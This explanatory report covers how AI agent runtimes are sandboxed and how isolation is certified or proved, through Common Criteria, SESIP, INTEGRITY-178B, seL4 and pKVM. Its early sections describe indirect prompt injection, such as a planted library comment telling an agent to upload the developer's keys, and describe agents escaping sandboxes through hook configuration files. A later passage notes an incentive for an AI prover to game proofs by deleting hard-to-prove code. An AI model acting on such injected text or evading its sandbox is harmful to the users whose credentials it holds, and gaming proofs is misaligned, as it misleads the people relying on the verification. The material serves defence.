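# Formal security certification of AI agent runtime isolation and privilege separation

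## What a security certificate covers and what an agent runtime is

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that turns the model's outputs into actions, such as running a command, editing a file or calling an online service. That software is called the agent runtime, or harness. A model can make mistakes, and an attacker can plant instructions in the material it reads, so developers put limits around the runtime. Isolation prevents one program from reading, changing or disrupting another except through permitted channels. Privilege separation splits a system into parts that each hold only the access they need, so an attacker who takes over one part does not gain the access held by the others.

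In security certification, an independent laboratory examines a product's protections, and a certification body vouches for the result. Smartcards, operating systems and hypervisors (software that runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart) have been certified this way for decades. Agent runtimes are much newer, and some certification terms fit them better than others.

### One bug fix, from output to effect

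Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a date parser that fails on 29 February. The runtime sends the model text containing the request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools, which can read a file, edit a file or run a command. The model can only produce text, so nothing on the computer changes when it returns a short structured passage that names the file-reading tool and gives the path of the parser's source code.

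The runtime parses that passage, checks it against its rules, opens the file and adds the contents to the text for the model's next turn. The model then outputs an edit, which the runtime writes to disk. Next, the model outputs a command to run the project's tests, and the runtime starts a new process to run them. That process may start others, which read settings, contact a package server or leave temporary files behind. The runtime returns the results to the model as text, and the loop continues until the model outputs a closing message instead of another tool call.

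All the security risk lies in the effects at the end of that chain, which by default can be far-reaching. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, an undated guide by the company's AI red team (staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses), points out that coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user. On a developer's laptop, those permissions often cover login keys, cloud credentials and every other project on the disk, none of which the date parser needs.

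The usual safeguard is per-action approval, under which a person confirms each action before the runtime carries it out. NVIDIA calls this the most common way to manage the risk, but notes that someone who has to confirm many prompts may start approving them unread. Dropping the approvals speeds up the work but removes the only reviewer who knows the task's purpose. That person might question why a date fix needs the folder of login keys, whereas a file permission can only block access to the folder regardless of the task's purpose. Without approvals, the developer has to anticipate harmful actions and block them in advance.

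According to NVIDIA, the main threat is indirect prompt injection, in which the agent reads text as data and then follows it as an instruction. The text can be in a pull request, a project's history, an instruction file or a tool's response. For example, an attacker could plant a comment in a third-party library with an instruction to upload the developer's keys. The attacker needs no flaw in the operating system, since the runtime would upload the keys with the developer's own permissions.

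One response is to have the runtime refuse certain commands. NVIDIA considers that insufficient, because the runtime can inspect a tool call before execution but can't control a subprocess once it starts. Attackers can therefore reach a forbidden tool through a permitted one. In the bug fix example, an agent that is allowed to edit and run the tests can run any code it can write.

NVIDIA therefore wants the operating system to enforce the limits, beneath the runtime, where they apply to every process however it started. It treats three as mandatory:

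- no network connections except to approved destinations;
- no writing outside the project's workspace;
- no writing to the agent's own configuration files, wherever they are.

The rule on configuration files matters because many of them define "hooks", commands that run automatically on some event, often outside the sandbox. An agent that can edit such hooks can run commands outside the sandbox without exploiting a flaw in it.

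### The isolation ladder

How well a boundary holds depends largely on what the confined code still shares with the rest of the machine.

An ordinary process is the lowest level of isolation. The operating system gives each process its own memory, so the test runner cannot overwrite the browser's memory, but the test runner can still open any file the user can. A restricted process also has a list of the files, network connections and system functions it may use. Seatbelt on macOS, AppContainer on Windows and Bubblewrap on Linux are tools for creating restricted processes.

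A container goes further and gives a program its own view of the file system, the network and the list of running processes, so that from inside it resembles a separate computer. It still runs on the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that manages memory, files and devices for every program. NVIDIA groups containers with the three restricted-process tools because code inside any of them can attack the host's kernel directly, and a single exploitable kernel flaw can give an attacker control of the whole machine. The step from restricted process to container is the least certain on the ladder, because a tightly restricted process may well expose less of the kernel than a carelessly configured container.

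gVisor is a middle option between a container and a virtual machine. It handles a program's system calls in a separate kernel that runs as an ordinary program. NVIDIA prefers it to a fully shared kernel but says its guarantees differ from those of full virtualization and may be weaker.

A micro-VM is a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get through the hypervisor. Virtualization slows things down somewhat, though NVIDIA finds the overhead is often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. The strongest isolation is a separate machine, which shares no processor or memory with anything worth protecting and is connected to it only by the network.

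Stronger isolation makes it harder for code to break out, but it doesn't limit the access the code already has. If a micro-VM contains the password to a company's live database, code running inside it can log in and delete the records while the hypervisor works perfectly.

Privilege separation addresses that problem. A modern web browser, for example, interprets pages in processes that cannot open the user's files. When a page offers a download, its process sends a request to a more privileged process, which decides where the file may go. An attacker who uses a malicious image to exploit a flaw in the page process therefore gains control of a process that holds little worth stealing. NVIDIA recommends the same principle for passwords and keys, with long-lived credentials kept out of the sandbox and a separate broker issuing short-lived ones for the task. The bug-fixing agent might receive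 a token that can change one branch of one repository and expires within the hour. An injected instruction could still make the agent misuse the token, but only on that branch and only until the token expires.

### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

All of this is advice from practitioners, and someone deploying an agent still has to find out whether a particular sandbox does what its vendor promises. Few buyers can check this themselves. Common Criteria, the international standard ISO/IEC 15408, is meant for such buyers. National security agencies and certification bodies developed it and recognize one another's certificates under an international agreement. Part 1 of Common Criteria (2022) sets out the procedure. The example used here is an imaginary applicant, the company that makes the bug-fixing agent's sandbox.

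The company starts by writing a security target, which states what the product claims to protect, against whom and under which assumptions. It might list the host computer's files as the asset, hostile code inside the sandbox as the threat, and an honest administrator as an assumption. The document then divides the protective measures into objectives for the product and objectives for its operational environment. The evaluation determines only whether the product meets its own objectives correctly. This division deserves the closest reading of anything in the file. If the company lists "the host's kernel has no exploitable flaws" as an objective for the environment, the laboratory takes it as given, whatever grade the product earns.

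The security target also defines the target of evaluation, which is the exact parts, version and configuration under examination. The target can be a whole product, part of one or a set of several. Under Common Criteria, nobody should present the evaluation of part of a product as an evaluation of the whole. Most products have many settings, and the guidance for the evaluated version may allow only one combination. If the laboratory examined the sandbox with network access off, a customer who turns it on is running a configuration that the evaluation did not cover.

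The company may also claim conformance to a protection profile, a reusable set of requirements for one type of product. Customers or technical groups typically write these profiles, which make rival products comparable. "Strict" conformance requires the security target to contain everything in the profile but lets it add more, while "exact" conformance limits its requirements to those in the profile.

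The laboratory's evaluators then check whether the measures in the security target would be enough to counter the threats if they worked as described, and whether the product implements its share of them correctly. Their technical report, which includes a pass or fail verdict, goes to the evaluation authority, which runs the national or regional scheme and monitors the quality of evaluations. The authority issues the certificate under its scheme's own rules, because Common Criteria does not specify the legal and administrative framework.

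Because the procedure is flexible, an evaluation can use irrelevant properties or unsuitable methods. The newest edition of Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), warns that this can produce meaningless results, and that an evaluation has meaning only for the properties and methods it used. Certificates from different years are also based on different editions of the standard. The members of the recognition agreement declare on Common Criteria's *Publications* page that assurance levels are equivalent across versions when one evaluation builds on another, so an older certificate keeps its assurance level for that purpose.

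### What the grades measure

The best-known part of a certificate is its evaluation assurance level (EAL). Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) defines seven levels, each specifying the evidence the developer must supply and the work the evaluators must do. Each level includes a component from a separate scale, AVA_VAN, which runs from 1 to 5 and sets how deeply the evaluators analyze vulnerabilities and how strong an attacker they assume.

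| Level | Title | Main additions to the evidence | Assumed attacker | AVA_VAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Interface description, user guidance, independent tests | Search of publicly known weaknesses | 1 |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic design, the developer's own test results | Basic | 2 |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Wider test coverage, controls on the development site | Basic | 2 |
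| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Modular design, source code | Enhanced-Basic | 3 |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Design in a restricted, precisely defined notation | Moderate | 4 |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | Mathematical model of selected security policies | High | 5 |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Mathematical specification and high-level design, complete independent retesting | High | 5 |

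Evaluators can complete EAL1 without the developer's help. According to Common Criteria, EAL4 is the highest level likely to be economical for an existing product. Above it, developers generally have to plan for the evaluation from the start. EAL7, the highest level, requires formal treatment of the specification and the high-level design, but it covers the source code with a mapping to the design and with tests rather than a mathematical proof.

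The words from Basic to High describe attack potential, a measure of the effort needed to exploit a weakness. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), guidance from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists the factors for one class of hardware: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to samples, equipment and the window of opportunity. A weakness that a student can exploit in an afternoon with public tools counts against a product at every level, while one that takes a team of specialists several months may not count.

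A product can therefore pass with known weaknesses. Under the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators need not test potential vulnerabilities that require a stronger attacker than the chosen level assumes, and they classify these as residual vulnerabilities instead. A residual vulnerability can later become exploitable as better tools reduce the time and expertise an attack requires, but the grade on the certificate stays the same.

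Products with the same EAL may have been tested against attackers of different strength. A developer may add individual components to an EAL or replace one with a stronger version, which Common Criteria calls augmentation and vendors usually advertise with a plus sign. The plus sign doesn't show which component was added or replaced. An EAL4 product augmented with AVA_VAN.5 has been tested against an attacker with High attack potential, whereas another "EAL4+" product may have an extra component that has nothing to do with attackers.

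An EAL grade records how deeply the evaluators examined the claims in the security target, not how much the product protects. The developer chooses those claims, so an EAL7 certificate could cover only one, such as that two partitions of a machine cannot read each other's memory, and exclude the network, the updates and the administrator's console. In practice, the highest grades favour narrow claims. According to Common Criteria, EAL7 currently suits only products with "tightly focused security functionality" that lends itself to extensive formal analysis. An agent runtime is close to the opposite, since it is a large, fast-changing program meant to do many different things.

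### SESIP's five levels

A second scale, SESIP, matters for agents because at least one hypervisor relevant to them holds its top grade. CEN's *Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms (SESIP)* (2023), the European standard EN 17927, adapts Common Criteria to the hardware and software beneath connected products. It keeps the main concepts but replaces the EALs with its own five levels. GlobalPlatform, which maintains the method, describes these levels in *Why SESIP?* (2026), a guide for the car industry. SESIP1 is a self-assessment by the developer. SESIP2 adds independent penetration testing without source code, against a Basic attacker. At SESIP3, the laboratory also receives the source code and assumes an Enhanced-Basic attacker. SESIP4 raises the attacker to Moderate and SESIP5 to High.

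A SESIP number from 2 upward corresponds to the AVA_VAN number, not to the EAL. GlobalPlatform describes SESIP5 as aligned with the attack potential of EAL5, which is confusing because Common Criteria assigns EAL5 only a Moderate attacker and High begins at EAL6. GlobalPlatform's summary lists source code, a security architecture and a basic modular design as requirements for SESIP5, but not the formal model that EAL6 requires. A SESIP5 certificate therefore covers the strongest attacker on the scale but involves a lighter examination of the design than EAL6.

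SESIP's mandatory threat model covers an attacker who works over a network and has no physical access to the device. CEN excludes attacks by untrusted software loaded onto the platform from this base model. Developers who want to cover them must claim additional "software attacker resistance" requirements, which deal with isolating the platform, its parts or its applications. Code that an agent has written or downloaded is untrusted software, so a SESIP certificate without one of these claims is little evidence that a sandbox will contain it, even at level 5.

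SESIP also has rules for stacking one evaluated component on another, and a sandbox always sits on such a stack. Each component comes with conditions that the layer above must either satisfy or pass further up, and by default the combination's level is no higher than that of its lowest-rated part. According to GlobalPlatform, if a supplier leaves a component that does some of the protecting outside the evaluation boundary, the next supplier up relies on a property that no one evaluated, and the certificate does not show the gap.

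### Three things people call "certified"

In ordinary speech and much marketing, "certified" can mean a certificate from a certification scheme, a machine-checked proof or a vendor's promise. These offer quite different kinds of assurance.

A certificate from a scheme such as Common Criteria or SESIP records that a laboratory examined one specific version of a product against stated claims and that an authority accepted the findings. The findings depend on human judgement and limited testing. GlobalPlatform's SESIP certificates expire after five years, and a security update can leave a customer with a version the laboratory never examined.

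A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument about a program, or a model of it, written so that a small, well-understood checking program can verify each step. It might prove noninterference, the property that activity in one domain does not affect what another can observe, except through permitted flows. If the proof's assumptions hold, no attacker can violate the proven property, however skilled or well funded, a guarantee that no penetration test can offer. But attackers can target the assumptions, and the theorem may leave out something that matters, such as how long an operation takes. The proof also relies on the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the claim to hold, including the hardware and often the compiler. A proof does not require a laboratory's involvement and does not earn a certificate by itself.

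A vendor's promise is a public statement that the company regards a boundary as a security boundary and will fix breaches of it. The promise isn't evidence that the boundary is strong now, but with it, researchers know which findings the company will treat as vulnerabilities, and customers can expect a fix. If a vendor instead describes its sandbox as a convenience and not a security boundary, customers should plan for code to escape it.

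### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to a certificate, a proof and a promise, and they make very different systems comparable.

- What was evaluated? For the bug-fixing agent, the answer might be the hypervisor under the sandbox, the sandbox, the runtime or some combination, always in a particular version and configuration. A certificate for the hypervisor does not extend to the runtime's hooks.
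- Against which attacker? Someone on the network, hostile code already inside the sandbox and a person holding the device are different opponents. An attacker who only writes text for the agent to read is different again, and needs no exploit at all.
- On what evidence? It may be the vendor's word, tests from outside, a review of the source code or a machine-checked proof.
- Under which assumptions? These include the honest administrator, the sound processor and the flawless kernel, along with every setting that the customer must leave alone. If the sandbox's security target assumes that nobody stores credentials inside it, a developer who copies in a cloud key to save time has already left the evaluated conditions.

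## Separation kernels: INTEGRITY-178B's certificate and seL4's proof

INTEGRITY-178B and seL4 are small operating system kernels that reached strong isolation in different ways. Either can serve as a separation kernel, a very small operating system core that mainly divides a machine into partitions and controls what flows between them. Green Hills Software, an American company, put INTEGRITY-178B, its operating system for aircraft, through a government-run evaluation. seL4 is an open-source kernel that began in Australia, and its developers wrote a machine-checked proof.

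### One machine that behaves like several

John Rushby proposed the separation kernel in 1981. Designers of secure systems were then trying to enforce an entire security policy inside the kernel, including rules about who could read which classified file. Real systems needed so many exceptions that the kernels became hard to verify. Rushby began with a simpler arrangement, in which each job has its own computer and the only connections are deliberately installed cables. A separation kernel has to reproduce that arrangement on one processor, with a partition in place of each computer. Verifying it means showing that information flows between partitions only through the channels the designer provided.

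The kernel then doesn't need to interpret the policy. Suppose one partition holds confidential files, another runs the network connection, and a third runs a filter that checks outgoing messages. The designer creates channels from the files to the filter and from the filter to the network, but none directly from the files to the network. The kernel ensures that nothing bypasses the filter, and the filter's developers must make sure it checks messages correctly. An agent sandbox that sends all traffic through an egress filter, which limits the outside addresses a program can reach, depends on the same division of labour.

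Aircraft makers adopted a variant of the idea to run several functions, some more critical than others, on one processor. In June 2007 the Information Assurance Directorate of the US National Security Agency (NSA) turned the idea into requirements that laboratories could test against, the *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (SKPP). The SKPP required so much beyond standard Common Criteria that its users needed help interpreting it. *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited*, by Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, later explained the intent behind the requirements and listed known errors.

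### What the 2008 evaluation examined

The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US Common Criteria scheme, published the result of the first INTEGRITY-178B evaluation in September 2008. According to NIAP's *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008), the target of evaluation was one version of the operating system on one model of plug-in computer card with a PowerPC 750CXe processor. The evaluated product included the card and processor, so the result did not extend to the same software on other hardware.

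The kernel controls memory, devices, communication and processor time. A system architect writes a fixed configuration file that defines the partitions, the programs and resources in each, the flows permitted between partitions and the schedule on which they run. The product has no file system, command shell or user logins, and it came without device drivers. Customers could write their own drivers and run them inside partitions, but the evaluated configuration excluded drivers that ran with the kernel's privileges.

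SAIC, a commercial laboratory, examined the design and the tests. Green Hills had automated its tests and instrumented them to confirm that they reached every instruction and branch. The evaluators rebuilt the product, ran the whole suite and read the tests' source code. They added few tests, most of which concerned the configuration tools, where a misleading option could cause an architect to make a mistake. The assurance requirements also included a formal model of the security policy and a formal demonstration that successive descriptions of the design matched. No evaluation method existed for some of the profile's requirements, so the evaluators devised one and the government's validators approved it.

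An NSA team then attacked the product with the kinds of tools the laboratory had used and others the team had built. It concluded that the kernel resisted an attacker with High attack potential. The threats in scope included a malicious program in one partition trying to reach data outside it, tamper with the kernel or exhaust shared resources.

People usually describe the result as "EAL6+", but according to the validation report, the product "doesn't technically satisfy" any evaluation assurance level, because the profile had replaced many standard requirements with its own. The product instead meets the profile's "High Robustness" requirements. Green Hills nevertheless announced an EAL6+ certification two months later, in a statement carried as Control Global's *Green Hills Software's Integrity OS gets NIAP security certification* (2008). The scheme itself eventually used the label too,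 in NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) for a newer version on the same card, which gives the assurance level as "EAL 6+, High Robustness". The grade is a fair shorthand for the depth of the work, but a buyer comparing it with another EAL6 certificate would be comparing different lists of requirements.

The assumptions matter as much as the tests. NIAP lists physical protection suited to the value of the data, trustworthy administrators, and a trained person who assigns programs to partitions correctly. Any program with unrestricted access to several classes of data must be trustworthy enough for all of them.

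Another assumption concerns covert channels, which carry information through side effects not intended as communication. A program might use a shared resource heavily to signal a 1 and lightly to signal a 0, while a program in another partition measures the delay. INTEGRITY-178B can eliminate most such channels and slow the rest, though doing so somewhat reduces performance. The evaluation assumed that where channels remained, the programs on the machine were trustworthy enough, given the data they could reach, to outweigh the risk that they would use those channels. An avionics supplier that wrote and tested every program can plausibly meet that condition, but someone who gives an agent confidential source code and lets it run whatever it writes probably can't.

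The validators also warned that customers who needed a numerical limit on leakage would have to analyse their own configuration. The customer guidance did not give the mathematical relationship between the kernel's settings and the channels' remaining capacity. The developer's covert-channel report contained most of the information needed, but Green Hills did not normally supply it. The company offered more detailed support under contract.

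### Why the US dropped the profile

*Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel*, an entry in the sec-certs database of security certificates, lists a 2009 maintenance update for a processor card from the Joint Strike Fighter programme. It also lists the original certificate as archived, with validity ending in July 2012.

The NSA withdrew the profile itself after trying to support evaluations against it. NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* attributes the decision to difficulties with "assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity" on complex commodity platforms. The notice reports no security flaw in INTEGRITY-178B. The difficulty was in applying the same scrutiny to ordinary computers. Their processors, firmware and devices are far more complicated than one embedded card and change much faster, so a manufacturer might well replace a workstation before evaluators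 had finished with it.

Avionics suppliers still disagreed years later about the profile's value. Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020) reported that some treated it as a guide to cybersecurity, while others thought it could address only comparatively simple embedded processors. INTEGRITY-178B was running the cockpit displays of Sikorsky's S-92 helicopter at the time. For agents, the critics' point matters more, because most agents run on laptops and cloud servers, the sort of commodity hardware on which the NSA found the profile unworkable.

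### Capabilities and the chain of proofs in seL4

seL4 controls access with capabilities. A capability is an entry, stored where only the kernel can change it, that identifies one object and the operations its holder may perform on that object. A program with a read-only capability for a page of memory can read the page but not write to it, and a program without any capability for the page can't touch it at all. Capabilities also govern communication, so a program can send a message to a service only if someone has given it a capability for that service's endpoint.

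That reverses the usual arrangement for coding agents, whose commands start with all the user's permissions. On seL4, the test runner from the date-parser example would start with no access. A designer could give it capabilities for its own memory and for a file service that handles only the project folder. It could not address the login keys, whatever file names it tried.

This works only if the kernel enforces capabilities correctly, which the proofs are meant to establish. The seL4 project describes several proofs that fit together, all checked with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

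The functional correctness proof is a refinement proof, which shows that the kernel's C code does only what a mathematical specification of its behaviour allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, the verified C code cannot contain buffer overflows, null-pointer errors or other undefined behaviour.

The binary correctness proof for seL4 extends verification from the C code to the machine code that the processor runs. This removes the need to trust the compiler, which can introduce errors while translating a correct program. The seL4 project has this proof for only some configurations.

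The security proofs are about the specification, but they also apply to the code through refinement. Integrity means an application cannot modify data without authority, availability means it cannot interfere with other applications' access to resources, and confidentiality means it cannot learn their information without authority. Another proof covers initialisation, in which a verified program reads a description of the intended capabilities and sets up the system to match.

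Confidentiality is the hardest of these to preserve when going from the specification to the code. Suppose a specification lets the kernel return either of two free memory blocks. An implementation that chose between them based on another partition's secret would satisfy the specification but leak the secret. The specification therefore must not leave such a choice open when a partition could observe the result.

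The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defects in the verified code since it completed the functional-correctness proof in 2009, and no integrity defects since it completed the integrity proof. This is the developers' own record, but it covers more than 15 years of deployment and about 10,000 lines of code. Over the same period, they found defects in unverified configurations, including the multicore version and the one that uses Intel's virtualization hardware. They also found small defects in verified configurations, in every class of code that the proofs left out, such as boot code and the handling of hardware.

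### Noninterference in two partitions

The confidentiality result is a form of noninterference. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave the classic definition in 1982, and it takes only a little notation. Treat the machine's history as a sequence of actions α, each performed by some partition. Let run(α) be the state the machine reaches after those actions, and let obs(s, d) be everything that partition d can observe in state s. A policy lists which partitions may influence which others, and every partition may influence itself. Finally, let purge(α, d) be the sequence that remains after deleting every action by a partition that may not influence d. The system satisfies noninterference if, for every sequence α and every partition d:

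obs(run(α), d) = obs(run(purge(α, d)), d)

In other words, partition d sees exactly what it would have seen if the partitions forbidden to influence it had done nothing.

In this example, a machine has two partitions. R runs an agent's tests, and V is a vault that holds login keys. The policy lets R influence V, so that R can send requests, but doesn't let V influence R. The designer gives R a one-message mailbox, which V can read and empty. If R writes to a full mailbox, the kernel returns "full"; otherwise it returns "ok".

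Suppose R writes a message, V reads it, and R writes another, receiving "ok" both times. The test for interference with R is to delete V's action and run the other two. R's first write still returns "ok", but the mailbox is now full when the second arrives, so that write returns "full". R's observations differ between the two runs, so the system fails the definition. Malicious code in V could leak a key to R one bit at a time by choosing whether to empty the mailbox, without ever sending R a message.

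One fix is to let each new message overwrite the old one and always reply "ok". R then gets two "ok" replies whether or not V acts, but V can miss messages, and R has no way to check whether V received them. This makes strict one-way communication awkward in practice, since most software is designed to receive acknowledgements.

When the same history is checked from V's side, purging deletes nothing because the policy allows R to influence V, so the two sides of the equation are identical. Noninterference does not limit what R sends through the permitted channel. If an injected instruction makes R send the vault a malicious login request to sign, the kernel can deliver the message without violating the theorem.

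Systems with a filter need a slightly different definition. Suppose the vault may send data to a filter and the filter may send approved data to the network, but the vault may not reach the network directly. The classic definition deletes the vault's actions when checking what the network observes, so it counts even approved data as a leak. Intransitive noninterference keeps a vault action if a later action by the filter could have carried its effect to the network. The seL4 project's list of caveats includes this version among the kernel's proved properties, subject to correct configuration.

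If R received extra processor time whenever V was idle, R could learn about V's activity by counting how much work it got done. seL4's confidentiality proof therefore applies between the domains of a special scheduler, not between arbitrary threads. Proofcraft (2026), the company that maintains and extends the proofs, explains that until recently developers had to compile one fixed schedule into the kernel for the system's entire life. Version 15.0.0 lets a system load different schedules for different phases, such as a boot phase with longer time slices. Each schedule still allots time in advance, which suits an aircraft better than an agent that waits for its model and then needs every core to compile a program.

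### Assumptions and current coverage

seL4's confidentiality proof covers only what its model counts as an observation, which excludes timing. If one partition's work pushes another's data out of the processor's cache, the second partition runs more slowly, but the proof treats a fast run and a slow run with the same contents as identical. Researchers at Trustworthy Systems, the Australian group where seL4 began, have been working separately on "time protection", which aims to close such channels, and Rob Sison reported on the state of its verification at the sixth seL4 Summit. INTEGRITY-178B's evaluators did consider timing channels, but left customers to limit those that remained. Neither kernel therefore comes with complete assurance against hostile code that measures delays.

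The proofs also assume that the processor behaves as modelled and that the kernel code that manages hardware details such as caches is correct. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists three further exclusions: the kernel's startup code, its debugging and profiling interfaces, and address translation for devices. The last matters for an agent that needs a network. Many network cards can write to memory without going through the processor, and computers use a component called an IOMMU to restrict where they write. Because the proofs do not cover the IOMMU, a compromised driver that controls such a card might overwrite another partition's memory, or the kernel's, without contradicting any theorem. The designer has to trust the driver or establish by other means that the IOMMU contains it.

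Proof coverage varies widely by processor. The table combines the project's list with the results Proofcraft announced in 2026. A dash means neither source reports a completed proof.

| Processor and configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, i.MX 6 board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, i.MX 8M Mini board | Yes | – | – | – |
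| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | – | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, except an optimised message path | Yes | Yes | See below |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality scheduling | Yes, since June 2026 | – | – | – |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, except an optimised message path | – | – | – |

Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports a proof of correct compilation for 64-bit RISC-V, but the project's own list omits this proof. The older 32-bit Arm configuration on the i.MX 6 is still the only one in that list with verified system initialisation.

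The x86 version of seL4, which agents on typical servers would need, has no security proofs, and its verified configuration does not include hypervisor mode. The 64-bit Arm version is more promising. It includes hypervisor mode, so a partition could hold a virtual machine with an ordinary operating system, and Proofcraft finished the confidentiality proof for this version in August 2026 with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

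All of these proofs cover only a single-core kernel. The project says in its caveats that the multicore version is unverified and is not expected to satisfy strong intransitive noninterference. The planned alternative is to run a separate copy of the kernel on each core, which keeps each copy close to the version already proved. Proofcraft presented progress on that work in April 2026.

seL4's proofs are not a certificate. The seL4 project cites them to claim the highest assurance of any operating system kernel, and its account of them mentions no certificate from Common Criteria or any other scheme. The proofs go deeper into the code than even EAL7 requires, but the INTEGRITY-178B evaluation also covered matters that a proof about code leaves out, such as tampering during delivery, misleading configuration tools and an outside team's attempts to break in.

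### Twenty person-years, or 102 days

The usual objection to the seL4 approach is the effort it takes. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites figures of about two person-years to build the kernel and 20 to verify it. The original proof was about 200,000 lines long, for fewer than 10,000 lines of C. At that ratio of effort, nobody could keep a proof up to date for an agent runtime that changes every week.

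AI has undermined that objection. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported security proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the verification company Theorem.

The project derived the statement to prove for each library from existing tests. Many open-source projects use fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to find crashes. A small test program called a fuzz harness passes each input to the library. According to Lim and colleagues, the project compiled each harness and library into one RISC-V program, with extra checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes. Software then combined the program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux processes to generate a theorem stating that the harness never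 fails. Claude wrote a proof, and the proof assistant Rocq checked it.

If Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the patched version. This created an incentive to "fix" a program by removing whatever was hard to prove, so the project penalised patches, rewarded proofs of exactly which inputs a patch affected, and audited every change.

The work produced 239 theorems, as some libraries have several harnesses. These theorems cover every input smaller than 64 MB, whereas fuzzing can only sample those inputs. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, one of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. The report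 puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total, and at about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions.

Such proofs are useful for agents, which often open files from untrusted sources. A malicious file can exploit a flaw in a parser to take over the process that reads it, and a verified parser prevents this in the uses its proof covers.

Lim and colleagues argue that this usage is often too narrow. They built a small example library that reads a stream in chunks. Its code mistakenly limits each read to the stream's total length instead of the length still unread. The harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it, so the mistake has no effect and the proof succeeds. But a real program that uses the library as intended might read 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream. The second read would run from byte 40 to byte 80, and the verified library would let the program read 16 bytes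 past the end of the stream.

Their alternative is a harness that can turn its input into any legal sequence of library calls, so that a proof covers every program that follows the library's rules. They have released harnesses of this kind for 29 libraries as challenges. These are harder to prove because the prover must handle sequences of any length and any state the library keeps between calls. Lim and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove, rather than how to prove it, and their example supports this well.

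The library proofs also concern a different property from seL4's, since a program that never crashes can still send a password to the wrong address. Their models cover only single-threaded programs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) allows a fairer comparison of effort, because it reports the verification of an entire operating system kernel, xv6, with the help of AI agents. xv6 is a small Unix-like system used for teaching at MIT, with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The work took 102 days, including the time to build the proof framework, and produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq.

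Their proof covers several things that seL4's leaves out, including startup code, multiple cores and direct memory access by devices. It shows that arbitrary user programs cannot corrupt the kernel's memory. It also exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official mathematical model of the RISC-V processor. The bug in the model is an example of a wrong assumption beneath a proof. But their proof doesn't cover noninterference, so one process might still learn another's secrets, and it doesn't guarantee that any process keeps making progress.

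Two people working for 102 days is well under one person-year, excluding the cost of running the AI, though the systems differ in what they prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also had to design the overall approach, and they wrote about three times as much text in prompts as in their long paper. Even so, 20 person-years is no longer a sensible estimate for verifying a small kernel. Experts still have to decide which theorem is worth proving and whether the hardware model is right.

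News searches found no published use of seL4 to host AI agents, though a research prototype could easily have gone unreported. The most natural design today would put the agent in a Linux virtual machine on a 64-bit Arm processor, and the credentials and network filter in separate partitions. Linux would remain unverified, so an attacker who took over its kernel would gain every capability the designer had given the virtual machine, including permission to send requests to the partition holding the credentials.

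## Android's pKVM hypervisor and its SESIP Level 5 certificate

Android phones already have an isolation layer similar to that design. Protected KVM, or pKVM, is a small hypervisor that Google built by extending KVM, Linux's virtualization software. It runs beneath Android's own kernel and supports protected virtual machines, whose memory Android cannot read. It is certified at SESIP Level 5, the highest level.

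Google added pKVM because of the size of the Linux kernel. According to Android's documentation, the kernel has over 20 million lines of code and changes so fast that exploitable flaws are difficult to rule out. Arm's TrustZone already offered some protection from the kernel by splitting the processor into a secure world and a nonsecure one. But every service that needs protection from Android then shares the secure world, and one flaw there can compromise the whole device. With pKVM, each service can have its own virtual machine.

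### A hypervisor beneath the kernel

Arm processors have up to four levels of privilege. According to *AVF architecture*, Android's guide to the virtualization framework that includes pKVM, apps run at the lowest level, the Linux kernel one level up and the hypervisor above the kernel. Firmware runs at the highest level.

The processor can translate each memory address twice, first with tables the kernel controls and then with tables the hypervisor controls. If the second set has no entry for a page of memory, the access fails. Ordinary KVM uses the second translation only while a guest (a virtual machine) is running. The guest therefore can't read the memory of the host (the phone's main system), but the host can read all of the guest's memory. pKVM applies the second translation to the host as well.

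When the phone starts, the Linux kernel briefly runs at the hypervisor's privilege level, sets up pKVM and then moves down a level. From then on, pKVM treats the kernel as untrusted. According to Android's *Security*, the part that enforces isolation is roughly 10,000 lines long, about the size of seL4. Google supports academic research that aims to prove pKVM's isolation properties, but the SESIP certificate does not depend on such a proof.

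### One page, donated and returned

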